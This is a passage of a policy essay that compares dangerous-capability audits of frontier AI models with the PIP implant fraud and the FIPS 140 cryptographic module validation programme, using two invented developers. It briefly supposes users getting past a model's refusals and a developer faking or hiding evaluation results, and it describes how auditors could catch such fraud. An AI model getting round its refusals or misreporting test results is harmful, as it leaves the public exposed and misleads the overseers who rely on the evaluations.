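However, the tests that the EU added are easier than a dangerous-capability evaluation. A laboratory can compare the gel in an implant with the gel in the approved design, but a frontier model has no approved design that lists everything it can do. The closest equivalent would be to check that the model on sale is the version the developer evaluated, but that check wouldn't show whether the evaluation was any good.

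### How much the fraud excuses

TÜV Rheinland's defenders can point out that PIP deliberately deceived everyone, and that detecting fraud is not an auditor's job. DGS and Afssaps partly agree, since they saw no obvious reason to think that even an unannounced inspection would have caught such an elaborate fraud.

That seems too generous to the auditors. Inspectors who had announced their visit found the fraud in two days once they had reason to examine the raw materials. In a Reuters report published by TradeArabia, a former manager said the scheme had lasted because PIP knew when regulators would come. He also said that the unapproved gel ran "like soapy water" and that staff could tell it from the approved gel by sight. An unannounced visit to the production line might well have exposed the fraud, although this relies on one person's recollection.

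An AI developer could commit a similar fraud by inventing test results or hiding bad ones, though there is no evidence that a certified developer has done this. An auditor could look for it in much the same way as for a missing delivery of gel. Suppose Laxton, the invented developer with the lenient limit, claimed that its model used a million tokens on each of 100 tasks. Its computing records should then show about 100 million tokens. If they showed 2 million, the auditor would have good reason to doubt the results, even without knowing any biology.

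PIP had to deceive its auditors because its approved design specified the gel it was supposed to use. But Laxton sets its own test and limit, so it can report a weak evaluation honestly and still pass. The argument that no audit can stop a determined fraudster therefore doesn't defend a standard that lets an honest company release a dangerous model.

Investigators would also have fewer warnings. Surgeons could see and report ruptured implants, but it still took years for enough reports to accumulate. A dangerous model might show no such sign before the first attack. The photographs of the drums may be a more useful precedent, because an employee who knows that a developer skipped a test can report it before anyone gets hurt.

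## FIPS 140: a security test fixed in US government purchasing

FIPS 140, the US government's standard for encryption products, requires a laboratory to test each product, whereas PIP's auditors never had an implant tested. Federal agencies can't rely on a product that hasn't passed. The standard has still been hard to replace. Its second edition came out in 2001, and agencies could choose products tested against it for new systems until September 2026.

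### What a laboratory tests

Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) are standards that NIST issues for federal agencies. FIPS 140 covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data and manage secret keys within a larger product. For example, when a tax official works from home, a module in her laptop encrypts the files she sends to the office.

The manufacturer must hire an accredited laboratory that it does not own and that did not help design the module. The laboratory checks the module against published test requirements in eleven areas, including how it manages keys and whether it tests itself. In some simple tests, the laboratory gives the module a text and a key and compares the result with the known correct answer. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the laboratory's report and decide whether to issue a certificate.

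A module can qualify at one of four levels. NIST's *FIPS 140-1* (1995) describes how the physical protection increases:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts; a program on a personal computer can qualify |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show whether someone has tampered with the module |
| 3 | The module erases its keys if someone tries to open its cover |
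| 4 | The module detects a break-in from any direction, such as someone cutting through the case, and erases its keys |

A manufacturer can aim for a low level, but it can't define Level 3 itself, whereas Laxton, the fictional AI developer, set its own pass mark.

Even so, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2001), the second edition of the standard, warns that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists several flaws in validated modules. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that NIST had approved and later withdrew amid suspicions that the National Security Agency (NSA) had built in a secret weakness. A laboratory could confirm that a module followed the method correctly, but a module that did so would also contain any such weakness.

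### A rule without waivers

If a federal agency decides that its information needs encryption, it has to use a validated module. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, data encrypted any other way counts as "unprotected plaintext", however good the encryption is.

Agency heads could once waive the rule if it would harm their agency's work or cost too much. Congress abolished waivers in 2002, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions for the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2003). The rule doesn't cover national security systems, such as military command networks. Private companies have to follow it only if they want to handle protected federal data, but many others ask for validated modules anyway.

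This is much firmer than anything US states have done with ISO/IEC 42001. Even Kentucky's law doesn't stop an agency from buying an AI system from an uncertified company.

### Eighteen years between editions

NIST's records give these dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 1994 | NIST issues FIPS 140-1 |
| 25 May 2001 | NIST issues FIPS 140-2 |
| January 2005 | NIST announces work on FIPS 140-3 |
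| July 2007 | First public draft |
| December 2009 | Second public draft |
| August 2012 | NIST asks for more comments on parts of the second draft |
| August 2015 | NIST asks whether to use international standards instead |
| 22 March 2019 | The Secretary of Commerce approves FIPS 140-3 |
| 22 September 2020 | NIST starts accepting modules tested against FIPS 140-3 |
| 21 September 2026 | Last day on which agencies can choose FIPS 140-2 modules for new systems |

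FIPS 140-2 included a promise to review the standard every five years. NIST began the review on time, and most of the delay came afterwards. According to NIST (2012), people who commented in 2005 supported keeping the standard but wanted technical changes. They then struggled to agree on which ones. The 2007 draft added a fifth security level. The 2009 draft removed it, as NIST (2009) records, and barred software modules from the top two levels. The comments on that draft were inconsistent, so NIST had to ask the public for more in 2012. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 PUB Development*, a timeline from about 2013, lists the date of every remaining step as "TBD".

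ISO and the IEC had meanwhile developed an international version, ISO/IEC 19790, from earlier editions of FIPS 140. Federal Register (2019), the official notice of the new edition, reports that there was no consensus to move forward until the international standard was revised in 2012. NIST did not ask the public about adopting it until 2015. Of the 17 organisations and individuals that replied, 11 supported a revised standard and one opposed it, but the new edition was not approved until 2019. Disagreement therefore explains the delay before 2012 better than the delay after it.

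The new edition made "few major technical requirement changes", according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. The main addition concerns non-invasive attacks, in which someone works out a key without opening the module, for instance by measuring its power use. Such attacks were well known long before 2019, but the rest of the old edition had lasted fairly well, partly because NIST kept the fastest-changing material elsewhere.

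### Keeping the tests in separate lists

FIPS 140-2 required modules to use approved algorithms but listed those algorithms in an annex that NIST could update separately. In November 2001, six months after issuing the standard, NIST approved AES, which became the most widely used encryption algorithm. Laboratories could test modules that used AES without waiting 18 years for the next edition.

NIST can also withdraw approval of an algorithm. Its transition schedule set 31 August 2020 as the last day to submit modules that relied on certain old RSA signature methods. Modules that still used them lost their active status the next day.

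FIPS 140-3 takes this separation further. It refers to ISO/IEC 19790 for the basic requirements, and NIST planned seven supporting documents on subjects such as approved algorithms, authentication and tests for non-invasive attacks. NIST can revise one without reopening the others. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing the algorithms that a quantum computer could break. Modules validated under FIPS 140-3 already include the replacements, so NIST didn't need a fourth edition to add them.

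NIST also tied FIPS 140-3 to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 rather than to the latest edition. One commenter had worried that the United States would have to accept whatever ISO's members wrote next. NIST replied that it could adopt a different standard or write its own if a future edition was too weak. Kentucky gave up that protection by referring to the latest version of ISO/IEC 42001.

### The secure version or the approved one

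Separate lists keep the tests up to date, but somebody still has to test every product. A certificate covers one exact version of a module, and a changed module can lose its validated status. Suppose an agency uses version 1.0, researchers find a serious flaw in it, and the manufacturer releases a fix as version 1.1 a few days later. The agency can keep using version 1.0, which is approved but unsafe, or switch to version 1.1 and treat anything that version encrypts as plaintext until it has a certificate.

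808bits reports that a FIPS-certified YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely, was less secure than the consumer model sold alongside it, because the self-tests that FIPS requires had caused a flaw. An agency that needed validated encryption couldn't simply switch to the consumer model.

NIST has a shorter process for modest changes. Under the 2007 rules, it charged no fee if a manufacturer had changed less than 30 per cent of the security-relevant features. In May 2018 NIST dropped a time limit that had kept some older modules from using one form of this process. The shorter process makes patches cheaper to approve, but it still requires reviewers, who have been in short supply.

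NIST acknowledged a "significant backlog" in a June 2022 notice. By July 2026, 285 modules were in review and another 234 were still in laboratories, according to FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. Only 614 had completed the process since it opened in 2020. NIST does not cause all of the delay. Its *Modules In Process List* explains that the next step may be up to the laboratory or the manufacturer, and that a review can't begin until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee.

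FedRAMP had to advise cloud companies whose new module wouldn't be ready when the old certificates lost their active status in September 2026. They could switch to another, already approved module. They could also keep the old module or start using the new one early, but they would have to record either choice as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP added that it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here".

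NIST has tried two ways to shorten the queue. In June 2024 it began issuing interim certificates, which last two years instead of five, for modules submitted before January 2024. NIST reports that this has greatly sped up its work, though the first interim certificates would have expired in mid-2026, when the queue was still long. It has also begun to process laboratories' reports automatically. Algorithm tests suit automation too, since a computer can compare thousands of outputs with the right answers, but a person still has to judge whether a Level 3 cover protects the keys.

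Some buyers apparently avoid the problem by buying a certified product and then switching off its FIPS mode. A sales engineer told 808bits that over 90 per cent of customers who buy FIPS-enabled hardware modules from one large manufacturer do this. This is one unnamed person's estimate, but it describes the same decoupling that researchers found among factories certified to ISO 14001. A laboratory test can show what a product does in the tested configuration, but buyers can still run the product in a different one.

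### The move to post-quantum encryption

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). FIPS 140 doesn't cover those systems, but civilian agencies are also under pressure because an executive order earlier in the year moved their deadline from 2035 to 2030.

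Validation does seem to be slowing them down. In August 2024, NIST published two of the main new algorithms, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Browsers already use post-quantum methods to agree on keys. But *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) found that by December 2026 only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either algorithm, and only 14 covered ML-DSA.

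OpenSSL, a free encryption library built into many products, added both algorithms in April 2025, but its validated module got a certificate only in November 2026, about 19 months later. Agencies may have to wait even longer if a manufacturer has built OpenSSL into its own program. Updating the copy on the agency's computer doesn't update the one inside that program, so the agency needs a new version of the program.

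Besides validation, agencies need the computers at both ends of a connection to support the new algorithms, and some equipment may need new circuit boards. Hurst's *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) gives the example of DNSSEC, a system that protects internet addresses from forgery, which agencies had to adopt by December 2009. They had guidance and a pilot project to practise on, yet nearly 17 years later NIST can still find federal domains without it. Six of the eight software certificates that cover ML-DSA date from November 2026, so the worst of the wait for software may be over. Agencies have about four years left, and validation has used up part of their time but has not made the deadline impossible to meet.

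Manufacturers may also have to change algorithms again. Otto reports that Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, although it doesn't break either in practice. If later research broke one of them in practice, NIST could quickly remove it from its list, but manufacturers would have to send new modules through the same queue.

### A certificate for one version of a model

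A dangerous-capability evaluation also applies to a particular version. Suppose a law let federal agencies buy only frontier models with a validated evaluation, and Stern, the more careful of the two invented developers, had its model validated in January. In February users find a way past the model's refusals, and Stern retrains it within a week. Agencies could still buy the version with the known flaw but not the repaired one, because it has no certificate.

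If the new certificate took 19 months, as OpenSSL's did, the law would be useless. Anthropic published five system cards in 96 days, an average of 24 days apart, and a developer keeping that pace would publish about two dozen more before the certificate was issued.

FIPS 140's shorter process for small changes would be hard to copy for AI models. An engineer can often show which lines of a program a patch has altered and which functions depend on them. But retraining can alter a model's behaviour in unintended ways, so Stern couldn't assume that its old biology results still held, and it would be safer to repeat the tests. A computer could probably rerun 100 troubleshooting tasks in hours, but getting qualified people to check the results would take longer.

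The tests would also become outdated faster. The correct AES output for a given text and key has not changed since 2001, and publishing the answers does not weaken the test. A published set of biology questions, however, could end up in a model's training data. Whoever maintained the list would have to keep some tasks secret and replace them often.

FIPS 140 does offer a workable way to divide the material. A framework could contain rules that should stay sensible for a decade, such as removing a model's refusals before testing. A separate list, perhaps drawn from the AI testing standards now in preparation, could contain the current test tasks, number of attempts and limits. A public body would need the authority to change that list without a vote of ISO's members, as NIST can change the list of approved algorithms.

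NIST's treatment of old certificates is a worse example to follow. Agencies can keep using FIPS 140-2 modules in existing systems. This is reasonable because replacing them all at once would be very disruptive, and most of the risk falls on the agency's own data. But if new tests showed that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, letting existing customers keep using it would put everyone else at risk.

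Urgent repairs would need an exception too. A law could let Stern release the retrained model at once and finish the evaluation within, say, 30 days. But the law would have to define repairs narrowly, or a developer could call every new model a repair.
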